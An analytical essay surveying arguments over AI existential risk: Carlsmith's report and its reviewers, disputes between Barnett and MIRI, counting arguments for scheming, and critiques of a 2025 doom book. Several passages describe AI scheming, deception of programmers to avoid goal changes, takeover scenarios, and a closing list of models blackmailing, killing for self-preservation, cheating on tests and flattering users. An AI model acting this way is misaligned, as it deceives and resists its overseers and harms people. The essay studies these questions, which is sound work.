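Thorstad's doubts about the third premise are easier to defend than the one-in-a-thousand probability he gives it. If the leading defences of instrumental convergence fall short, as he argues, that is a good reason not to believe the premise. But to justify a probability that low, he also needs a reason to be nearly certain that aligned systems will not be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. Critics of AI risk often treat a claim that nobody has shown to be true as almost certainly false, and proponents often make the opposite mistake.

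Aschenbrenner's 0.5% lies between the two extremes but is well below Carlsmith's figure. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he said he disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about correction and catastrophe. He expected people and other AIs to keep a misaligned system in check, as competing countries and companies do with each other. His example was China, which he described as a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and which has not taken over the world. He thought a takeover would require either a very sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems that all deceived people in the same way for years.

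Carlsmith denied that his argument needed either. He replied that no single human rules the world, and humans compete with each other constantly, but chimpanzees still have very little say in what happens to them. People could end up in the same position among many competing AIs. If nobody knew how to build an aligned AI, it would not be a coincidence for many systems to go wrong together, because they would share a cause. When Aschenbrenner suggested ordering one AI to fight another, Carlsmith asked how people would control the AI they had armed.

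By the end of this exchange, Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed on a fairly narrow point. Aschenbrenner needed to show that people, together with the tools they can control, would stay competitive with systems they can't control. Carlsmith thought they might for a while, but not permanently. The example of China doesn't settle this, because people in rival countries are as intelligent as people in China.

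Aschenbrenner's largest numerical difference from Carlsmith was on the first premise, which he put at 25% and Carlsmith put at 65%, a factor of 2.6. They differed by a factor of about two on both correction and catastrophe. AI progress since 2021 has made low probabilities for the first premise hard to defend. If that premise is certain, Aschenbrenner's other estimates give a total of about 2%, and Carlsmith's original ones give about 8%. The progress has therefore narrowed part of Carlsmith's disagreement with Aschenbrenner but has had almost no effect on his disagreement with Thorstad, whose total barely changes.

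Nate Soares gave a high estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix. Its three premises are that people can build the systems, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and that the misaligned ones will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%.

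Soares's 95% on the second premise requires only that alignment take longer than the gap between the first team building a dangerous system and someone releasing one, not that it be harder than anything engineers have done before. He compared hoping that alignment will be easy to a programmer hoping that the code has no bugs. He also expected developers to see warning signs and carry on. For example, he suggested that a company might catch its AI planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans were no longer visible. Carlsmith expected a much stronger reaction to anything so blatant, but was less sure about subtler signs.

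Soares and Carlsmith differed most on the last premise. Soares thought an AI would rarely be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everybody, so there would be few large disasters to learn from, and he doubted that anyone would learn from them. He counted the coronavirus pandemic as a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and was willing to bet that governments would not even ban the riskiest research on viruses in response. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but pointed out that the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, did hold nuclear power back. He imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and thought the world would then threaten to bomb data centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but said it was too specific an outcome to expect.

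Carlsmith also said he had been thinking of revising his answer on the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to humanity losing everything than he had allowed. Soares could name the number he thought was wrong and say why, whereas a general complaint about "the core arguments" could hardly have achieved even this small concession.

One LessWrong reader had hoped the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith would produce a decisive argument that training will fail to give an AI the intended goals, but felt that the two had agreed to disagree about it. The reader found MIRI's picture plausible but could not "pass an ideological Turing test" for someone more than 95% sure of it. So even a careful and sympathetic reader may be unable to explain why a proponent is so confident, which counts against blaming every critic who fails to do so.

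### The superforecasters

Most of these reviewers already knew the field. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later recruited 21 "superforecasters" to review Carlsmith's report and assess the same premises. They were chosen for their exceptional results on earlier forecasting questions about world events, though some were also experts on AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project after its first sponsor, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed.

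The superforecasters first gave their probabilities independently, in almost the same survey the earlier reviewers had taken. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

They gave the first three premises probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's. They were therefore more pessimistic than he was about the difficulty of alignment, which proponents often suspect their critics of failing to grasp. They gave the remaining premises lower probabilities than he did, with 25% for severe damage, 5% for the loss of human power and 40% for that loss being an existential catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%.

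Their doubts were mostly about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, so repeating that alignment is hard would do little to answer them. A proponent would have to explain why governments, companies and other AIs would fail to contain a system that had already done great damage. Aschenbrenner and Soares also disagreed on this point.

The superforecasters' 1% applies only up to the date in the question. In a separate part of the project, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The two questions differ in more than their dates, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how the risk grows over time.

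Carlsmith did not move far towards them. He said that most of their written arguments he had read so far had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much a record on shorter questions should count on one about 2070. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. But he became somewhat more doubtful of his own view, and he described them as reaching lower numbers "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments." It would have been easy to say that they had missed the point. (A later study, in which both sides worked together for eight weeks, tests more directly whether such disagreements survive discussion.)

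### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from how he had divided up the problem. If someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain gives each premise a probability of about one half, three premises yield about 12.5% and six yield about 1.6%. Carlsmith's answer falls between the two. Soares calls this mistake the "multi-stage fallacy", and Kokotajlo also raised it.

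The multiplication itself is sound. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the same rule holds for any number of them. The danger lies in the probabilities people put into it. Someone may forget to assume the earlier steps when judging a later one, or may shrink from saying 95% even when the earlier steps make the next very likely. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump poor odds of winning the Republican nomination in 2016 by multiplying his chances of surviving one stage after another. If Trump survived the early stages because he was a very effective campaigner, he was also likely to survive the later ones.

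Soares proposed breaking up *survival* in the same way. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research community that takes it seriously. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares did not endorse these figures, but used them to show that whichever outcome has to satisfy every condition tends to look unlikely.

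Carlsmith answered that some claims do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. In his view, the skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and treating any shared cause, such as Trump's talent as a campaigner, as a separate premise. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for AI, because people must build the systems, alignment must be a real problem, and humanity must fail to deal with it. He also pointed out that survival doesn't strictly need all three of Soares's conditions, since a poorly prepared research community might still solve an easy problem.

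Carlsmith had acknowledged the bias in his report before this exchange and added the three-premise version partly to guard against it. That version also comes to about 5%. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in six steps.

Soares's own figures suggest the effect is real but modest, at least for him. He reached 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians for each premise multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Some of that difference may be arithmetic, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's total.

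None of this comes close to explaining the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. Given the same three premises, they still differed by a factor of about 17. Most of that difference came from their expectations about how developers and governments will behave and whether a disaster will come early enough to learn from. The objection about multiplication is a fair warning about all the low totals, including the superforecasters', but a proponent who uses it to dismiss those totals ignores the reasons given for them.

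### Critics outside the exercise

The reviewers whose exchanges with Carlsmith are described here did engage with the core argument, and by his account so did the superforecasters. They took the argument in a form he had chosen, disputed particular premises and gave reasons that would matter if correct. But they had accepted an invitation to read a long report and fill in a questionnaire about it. Someone who thinks the whole subject is silly would probably have declined, so their engagement is weak evidence of how critics in general behave.

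Some academics have done similar work without such an invitation. Thorstad, writing on the singularity hypothesis (the idea that self-improving AI will set off an explosion of intelligence), argues that each improvement is likely to be harder to find than the last. This is a bigger problem for MIRI's version of the case than for Carlsmith's, which doesn't require an explosion. Instrumental convergence has attracted the most attention. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to attempts to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that it would lean towards leaving less to chance and keeping its desires unchanged, but not towards most of the other subgoals on Bostrom's list. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that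 Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* replies to a version of the case with only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity.

There might be more such papers if journals were more willing to publish them. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad said that the most common reason leading journals reject his critiques of effective altruism is that referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve an answer. They may be right about the positions, but a proponent could fairly complain that they had not engaged with the arguments. Their rejections also make it harder for critics who have engaged to publish their work.

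## Matthew Barnett's dispute with MIRI over what had been argued

Carlsmith gave his reviewers a single text with numbered premises, whereas MIRI's writers have made their case in essays, talks and forum comments over more than fifteen years. Critics can easily misstate an argument spread across so many sources, and proponents under pressure can easily say they never made the argument being criticized. Much of the old writing is still online, so readers can sometimes check who is right.

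Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) with two others, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong in 2023. He argued that MIRI's writers had once expected one part of alignment to be hard, and that because GPT-4 was already fairly good at it, they should now think alignment somewhat easier than they used to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, replied that he had misunderstood the argument. The old texts support them on the point they pressed hardest, which Barnett had not disputed, but give him a good deal of support on the point he did dispute.

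### Understanding, specifying and caring

An AI could *understand* human values, meaning it could predict what people would approve of. It could help people *specify* those values by answering reliably when they ask how good an outcome is. Or it could *care* about them, meaning it acts to bring about good outcomes. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, and an AI that describes them honestly might still pursue something else.

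Barnett's post was about specifying, which he defined as writing into a computer an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as ordinary people do. Such a function was important to how many theorists pictured advanced AI in the 2010s. Designers would supply a function V that scores every outcome, and the machine would take whichever action had the highest expected score. If V left out something people value, the machine would sacrifice it whenever doing so raised the score. Designers therefore had to both get V right and build a machine that maximised it.

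Yudkowsky had shown how badly a wish can go wrong in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever future its user describes. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device can comply by throwing her out of the building. The device also has a button for users to press if they regret a wish, and it avoids futures in which anyone presses the button. This doesn't rule out bad outcomes, because a burning beam can crush the user before they press it.

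Barnett said that GPT-4 doesn't behave like this. It generally does what its users mean, even when their words could mean something else, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as V. He also said that this would not make any AI care about V.

### How MIRI's writers replied

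In the comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but their quality is not what prevents people from building it.

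Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. His post had rejected as a straw man the idea that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. Yudkowsky had therefore attacked a misstated version of Barnett's claim, which is what proponents accuse their critics of doing. Barnett guessed that Yudkowsky was answering the many people who do make the cruder claim.

Soares made a similar mistake, apologised when Barnett pointed it out, and tried to restate Barnett's argument, though he said he still only partly understood it. Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one, which Barnett called high-quality engagement. After another exchange, Bensinger said he now saw the difference between specifying values and understanding them, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like the one Barnett described an important part of the problem.

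This is a different answer from Yudkowsky's, and it does address what Barnett wrote. Bensinger also asked what GPT-4 added, since designers could already have an AI ask a human what is good. Another commenter replied that a human adviser would be slower and less intelligent than the system asking for advice, and could not take in the whole situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system itself. Old quotations can help show whether MIRI's writers used to treat specification as hard and important, but they can't settle this disagreement.

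### What the texts from before 2020 contain

The best evidence for MIRI's correction is Bensinger's 2013 post *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence would know the difference but would still pursue the goal its programmers had given it, which they would have had to choose before the machine was clever enough to help them.

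Yudkowsky made the point more vividly in a 2016 talk. In his story, programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and as it becomes more capable it proposes giving people heroin, which the programmers forbid. Later it thinks of altering people's brains to produce natural opiates, works out that the programmers would object, and behaves reassuringly so that they won't change its goal. Meanwhile it seems to be getting new moral problems right, which delights them. So seven years before Barnett's post, Yudkowsky had described an AI that does well on moral questions but has a terrible goal.

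MIRI's 2017 research agenda, written years before GPT-4 appeared, draws the same distinction between understanding and caring. It uses an example from evolution. People can understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

But MIRI's writers also discussed specification in these years, and treated it as more than a detail. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure the machine is correctly connected to the resulting objective, which covers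 both of the designers' tasks.

Bensinger explained that the cauldron example was meant to illustrate a theoretical puzzle. It is hard to define preferences that a powerful machine could maximise without serious side effects, even for a task that sounds as easy as filling a cauldron. This account is reasonable, but it also partly supports Barnett, because difficulty in defining a safe goal is a difficulty in specification, even if it reappears when developers train an AI.

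Barnett's most direct quotation comes from a 2017 page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects. The author, whom Barnett assumed to be Yudkowsky, described the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. The author added that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem." This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement that such a function was never important to MIRI. However, "the whole problem" might mean only the problem of value identification. A function that can score any possible state of the universe would also do far more than a chatbot that gives sensible answers about familiar situations. Barnett accepted that people could read the passage in other ways.

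Even the 2013 post is less one-sided than its title suggests. The AI in it follows its given goal too faithfully, and the fault is in the goal. Barnett noticed this, and Bensinger largely agreed, adding that he had written the post before he worked at MIRI and that some of it now looked false to him, such as the assumption that people could write an AI's goals by hand.

Barnett could have quoted another passage from that post. Bensinger wrote that it is easy to reward a machine for getting smarter, but hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. AI companies now do something close to this when they train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. (The raters reward answers they approve of, which aren't always correct, so Bensinger may still be right about questions that are too hard for people to judge.)

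Some texts fit either reading. In the abstract of one version of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares attributed the danger to a poor fit between human intentions and "formal specification". In another version, he warned that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as intended. Both can be true, since a badly specified goal is one reason a machine might understand its designers and still fail to do what they intended. Soares also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett took this to be about getting human values out of data, while Bensinger thought it was about finding the right part of an AI's internal model and connecting it to the AI's goals.

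The Outcome Pump story is just as hard to use as evidence. Yudkowsky later added a note complaining that people misrepresent the story, which he says is about how much has to go into an AI's goals. Both his account and Barnett's fit the story, because the Outcome Pump has no mind and so can neither understand its user nor fail to care.

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI was talking about preferences rather than predictions "always in every instance". The passages the two sides quoted mostly support him, since they concern what an AI will pursue. But several treat choosing the right goal as a serious part of that problem. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares wrote that he had long placed the "lion's share" of the difficulty in pointing a powerful mind at anything, rather than in choosing the target. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI regarded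 the remaining difficulty as smallish but not trivial.

### How much GPT-4 should have changed

The size of that remainder determines how much Barnett's argument should have moved MIRI. Suppose a good outcome requires people to specify the right goal and then build an AI that cares about it. As an invented example, if the chance of the first step is 50% and the chance of the second, given the first, is 5%, the chance of both is 2.5%. If GPT-4 raises the chance of the first step to 90%, the chance of both becomes 4.5%. Both sides could therefore be partly right. The chance of success rises, as Barnett's argument suggests it should, and nearly doubles, but someone who accepts this can still be more than 95% sure of failure.

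Yudkowsky did say that language models had changed his view. He wrote that if they end up at the centre of advanced AI, that is a small reason for hope, because people might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of how such a system thinks. He thought the success of deep learning was a much bigger reason for pessimism, since nobody can read what goes on inside the networks. Overall, his view had moved in the opposite direction from the one Barnett had asked for.

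Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. He also said that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been "needlessly confusing", and that its writers should have been more explicit about how hard it is to get an AI to adopt an intended goal at all. These admissions help explain how a careful reader could have arrived at Barnett's interpretation.

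A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been too careless with his language and that arguing in MIRI's terms had been a mistake, but he hadn't changed his mind about the content. He restated his main idea as a claim about AI safety theorists in general, particularly on LessWrong around 2015. Many of them, he said, expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly and to disastrous extremes, whereas today's language models usually do what their users mean. This version doesn't depend on what three people at MIRI believed, but it is harder to check because no single text represents the views of everyone who wrote about AI safety in 2015.

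### The dispute over counting arguments

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, the critics who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%, got a similar answer when they attacked what proponents call counting arguments. A counting argument starts from the fact that many different goals could produce good behaviour during training. A system might behave well because it wants what its developers want, or it might be a schemer, which behaves well only to gain power later. Since a schemer could have almost any final goal, proponents argue that there are far more possible schemers than well-meaning systems, and that training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

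Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, took this argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming. They objected that having more possible schemers makes one a likely result only if training is about equally likely to produce each possible system. By the same reasoning, neural networks should fail on anything outside their training examples. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions and a network has learned the right answers to ten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. Based on counting alone, we would expect the network to do no better than chance on the new questions. In practice networks often do much better, so training must favour some possibilities over others.

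Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critics had attacked the wrong version of the argument. He defends a version that gives more weight to systems that are simpler by the standards of the training process, and then considers whether schemers still outweigh well-meaning systems. The success of neural networks on new examples does not count against this version, because simple rules tend to carry over to new cases.

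A commenter under Barnett's post had made much the same argument four months before Hubinger, so Hubinger did not need to invent this version to escape the objection. The commenter said that what matters is how simple the intended goal is compared with the unintended ones, given everything the AI knows about the world. As AI improves, everything becomes easier to point to, including human values.

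Belrose and Pope hadn't invented their target either. Carlsmith had discussed the argument at length, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar one in material accompanying their 2025 book, where they explain that there are many ways to perform well in training. So "wrong version" is too strong if it suggests that nobody holds the version Belrose and Pope attacked. At most, they attacked a weak man, a weaker version of the argument that some people do hold. But they claimed in their title that counting arguments provide "no evidence", which they could not establish without also refuting Hubinger's version.

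### Signs of a moved target

When proponents say a critic has misread them, they may be right, or they may be denying that they changed the argument after someone answered it. The two cases look alike from outside, but some evidence helps to tell them apart.

A fair correction usually rests on an earlier text that states the corrected claim, not one that is merely compatible with it. Yudkowsky's defenders insisted on this standard when Barnett brought up a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett thought this gave some support to the view that Yudkowsky had seen AI's poor grasp of human concepts as a major part of the problem. One defender objected that a quotation can be consistent with a claim without supporting it. That is right, and it applies to MIRI too. The 2013 post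 and the 2016 talk show that MIRI's writers distinguished understanding from caring, but not that they thought specification was unimportant.

Another good sign is that the correction exposes the argument to new objections, and each reply in the resulting exchange makes a definite claim that the other side can dispute. If the hard part is making an AI care, critics can ask why that should be harder than making it understand. A defender of MIRI's view answered that reality punishes false beliefs but not bad preferences. 1a3orn, the LessWrong user who had explained why engineers ignore AI risk, replied that developers can use training to punish whatever they choose, including bad behaviour. The defender answered that an AI with an unrelated goal would earn the same rewards if it had worked out that pleasing its trainers served that goal.

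Some of MIRI's sympathisers also named observations that would count against their views. Vojta Kovarik said he would change his view if developers could, without adding separate filters, make language models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules. Soares predicted that the next generation of language models, if trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with ideas like coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what wiser people would want). He called this only a tangential test. Hubinger's version of the counting argument can also be challenged, because it depends on which goals count as simple in training, though nobody has an easy way to measure that.

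MIRI's case would also be stronger if other proponents had read the argument the same way before the dispute began, but the record is mixed. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* (2015), a LessWrong user described Yudkowsky's view much as he does himself, saying that the AI would understand perfectly well that people didn't want a dopamine drip and "just won't care". Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, understood the standard illustrations differently. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), she described them as stories about a person who tries to write down what is valuable and forgets something such as boredom or consciousness. She suggested that machine learning would come much closer than a handwritten description, as it does with pictures of faces.

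Grace takes the risk from AI seriously, and her suggestion was close to the argument Barnett made four years later. When sympathetic readers disagree about what an argument means, its writers are partly responsible, and a critic who follows one of the natural readings has not simply failed to engage. Bensinger's admission that MIRI's terms were confusing answers such a critic better than a flat denial that anyone there ever meant what the critic took them to mean.

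## The Mechanize founders' essay on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, which gave Matthew Barnett a single, recent text to argue with two years after his dispute with MIRI. In November, he and his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, answered it in an essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In the essay, they argue that no observation could count against the case for doom, which is the most serious of the complaints that critics express with the word "vague".

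In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. They expect machines to eventually surpass people at everything, as they already have at chess. They argue that because developers grow these systems through training and don't understand what goes on inside them, the systems will end up with preferences that nobody chose and that have little to do with human welfare. Whatever those preferences are, instrumental convergence would lead a superintelligence to seek power, and it would kill everyone as a side effect. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

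### The company's interest

Mechanize is working on automating software engineering, and its long-term goal is "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". Nick Laing quoted this goal in a January 2026 discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the essay's arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, given how much the founders stand to gain. Yarrow Bouchard replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low.

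Barnett thought money was a very weak explanation for Yudkowsky's views, and admitted that he stands to profit far more from his own views than Yudkowsky does. He said he formed them before he had any plan to start a company, and his 2023 LessWrong post is consistent with this. The founders' financial interest is a reason to check whether they have left out inconvenient evidence, but it doesn't affect whether their arguments are sound.

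### Whether there is a standard argument to answer

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say that they want to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but that those people share no standard argument or single text. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it comes closest to a canonical case.

The Mechanize founders are right that no text unites the field, but critics can answer the arguments without one. Carlsmith's report, which numbers its premises, had been public for more than four years when the essay appeared. On the EA Forum, a reader named Tristan said that critics can consult several texts and answer the best version of the argument, as academics routinely do. Tristan did not find the book's version particularly strong. He or she also thought its emphasis on alien preferences was unnecessary, because a superintelligence that pursued anything short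 of what humanity as a whole wants could be disastrous even if its preferences resembled those of an ordinary selfish person.

Bouchard replied that this was a different argument. Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on alien preferences, so a critic who removed them would be refuting something the pair don't believe. Bouchard also thought a reviewer could reasonably assume that a new, carefully written book contained its writers' best case.

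The book was the obvious text to address in answering Yudkowsky and Soares. But the founders open the essay by promising to answer everyone who thinks Mechanize's work is dangerous, and they don't. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AIs having alien motives, and his estimate of the risk was far below certainty. Bouchard, who admired the essay, agreed that refuting the book would not refute AI safety researchers in general. The founders' conclusion is more careful than their opening, and attacks only the book's "extreme thesis". A reader who thought the essay had refuted the case for AI risk altogether would be treating the book as a weak man.

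### Parables and the analogy with evolution

The founders also complain that the book offers stories instead of evidence. In the chapter on why AI will have the wrong goals, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company and its AI, but effectively no research on real systems. One of the book's three parts is a story about Sable, an AI that takes over the world. Other reviewers had the same reaction. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book's case a "daisy chain of thought experiments", and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, expresses disappointment at not finding a detailed account of how modern AI works.

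This is mostly a complaint about the writing. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk and then summarised most of the chapters in a sentence or so each. Peter Wildeford's review reduces the book to eight points, which Max Harms of MIRI reproduces with approval in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). So readers can find the premises, and the parables would be a problem for the argument itself only if one of them were the sole support for a premise.

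The essay most likely engages with a core argument when it discusses the comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to leave descendants, but nobody could have predicted from this that they would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a trained AI to be just as hard to predict. The founders reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. The founders think this is more like how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will almost certainly come to think so too.

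One commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answered that developers set all those parameters only through a simple measure of error and a fixed rule for updating, both of which would fit easily into DNA. That is a good point about how little developers specify by hand, but it leaves out the training data, which developers also choose and which contain an enormous amount of information about what people value. S.K. objected to the example of the child, because societies that condemned extramarital sex did not reliably prevent it. This contradicts the founders less than it seems to, because an upbringing can be a better guide to what people will call wrong than to what they will do when tempted. Proponents, however, are mainly worried about what an AI will do.

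Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument without appealing to evolution. He argues that training a system to succeed tends to produce a mind with many competing drives, whose balance happens to yield good performance during training. He says that current systems show signs of such drives and that developers' fixes usually hide the symptom. In his example, researchers painstakingly get a model to follow its rules, but it breaks them when a user switches to Portuguese. In this form, the argument doesn't depend on a parable and makes claims about existing AI that researchers can check.

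### Whether present systems could refute the theory

The founders ask what the book's theory predicts about AI systems that precede superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The founders conclude that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

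Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate part of this. They write that a chatbot saying it is friendly is little evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it said so. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody takes it seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison to a colleague is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of hidden malice. It is a weaker reply to the book, because people have long experience with colleagues and none with superintelligent machines, and because colleagues, unlike AI models, haven't been trained for months with rewards for seeming generous. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without people, so even one with terrible goals would gain nothing by destroying them now.

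Still, Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss good behaviour entirely. In the book's online appendix, they list six kinds of bad behaviour and say that these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, the absence of such behaviour would have been evidence against the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that good goals are very hard to instil, and expects to see such incidents with a probability of 90% if that is true and 60% if it is false. Seeing the incidents should raise their estimate from 50% to 60%, but not seeing them should have lowered it to 20%. By the same reasoning, the good behaviour of most chatbots on most days must be some evidence against the theory, although it may be weak.

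The founders say that no evidence could refute the theory, but also that the evidence points against it. These complaints are consistent only if the first is about Yudkowsky and Soares rather than their theory. The founders say that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to every surprise by claiming that their theory allowed for it. Whether that accusation is fair depends on what they said beforehand.

Some EA Forum commenters thought it was a mistake to demand evidence. One argued that the case for AI risk has to be partly logical because the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour early, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Logic can show that a danger follows from certain premises, but some of these premises are claims about how training works, and those claims need evidence.

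People can test parts of a forecast about systems that nobody has built, such as whether training gives weaker systems the goals their developers intend. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* described a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In a 2004 experiment, researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight section. The commenter argued, fairly, that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting such failures because other researchers had noticed them before MIRI existed. But the experiments also show that people have been able to test one premise of the case for decades, and that some of the results support it.

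Proponents have also made predictions about the speed of progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI will advance smoothly, put the chance of a sudden jump at 30% in 2018. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he did. Yudkowsky has been wrong too. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, points out in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book, that he once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has been between those levels for years.

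These predictions are about ability, but the book's most distinctive claim is that methods which keep weak systems in check will fail on a superintelligence, so success with weak systems can't refute it. The founders' complaint is strongest against this claim. Collier makes a similar complaint, that the book uses facts about current AI only when they help its argument. She notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to build AI by hand. Harms sees no problem in this, because the argument was never about a particular kind of AI. But if the argument would apply to any kind of AI, the workings of today's models support it less than the book's long discussion of them suggests.

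### What the models have done

The six kinds of behaviour in the appendix are:

- Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and scheming
- several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler"
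- ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update
- chatbots driving some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide

Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien drives. The founders reply that all of them, including the Hitler example, are recognisably human and rare. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent. They argue that if superintelligent people would be acceptable, so would superintelligent machines of similar moral character.

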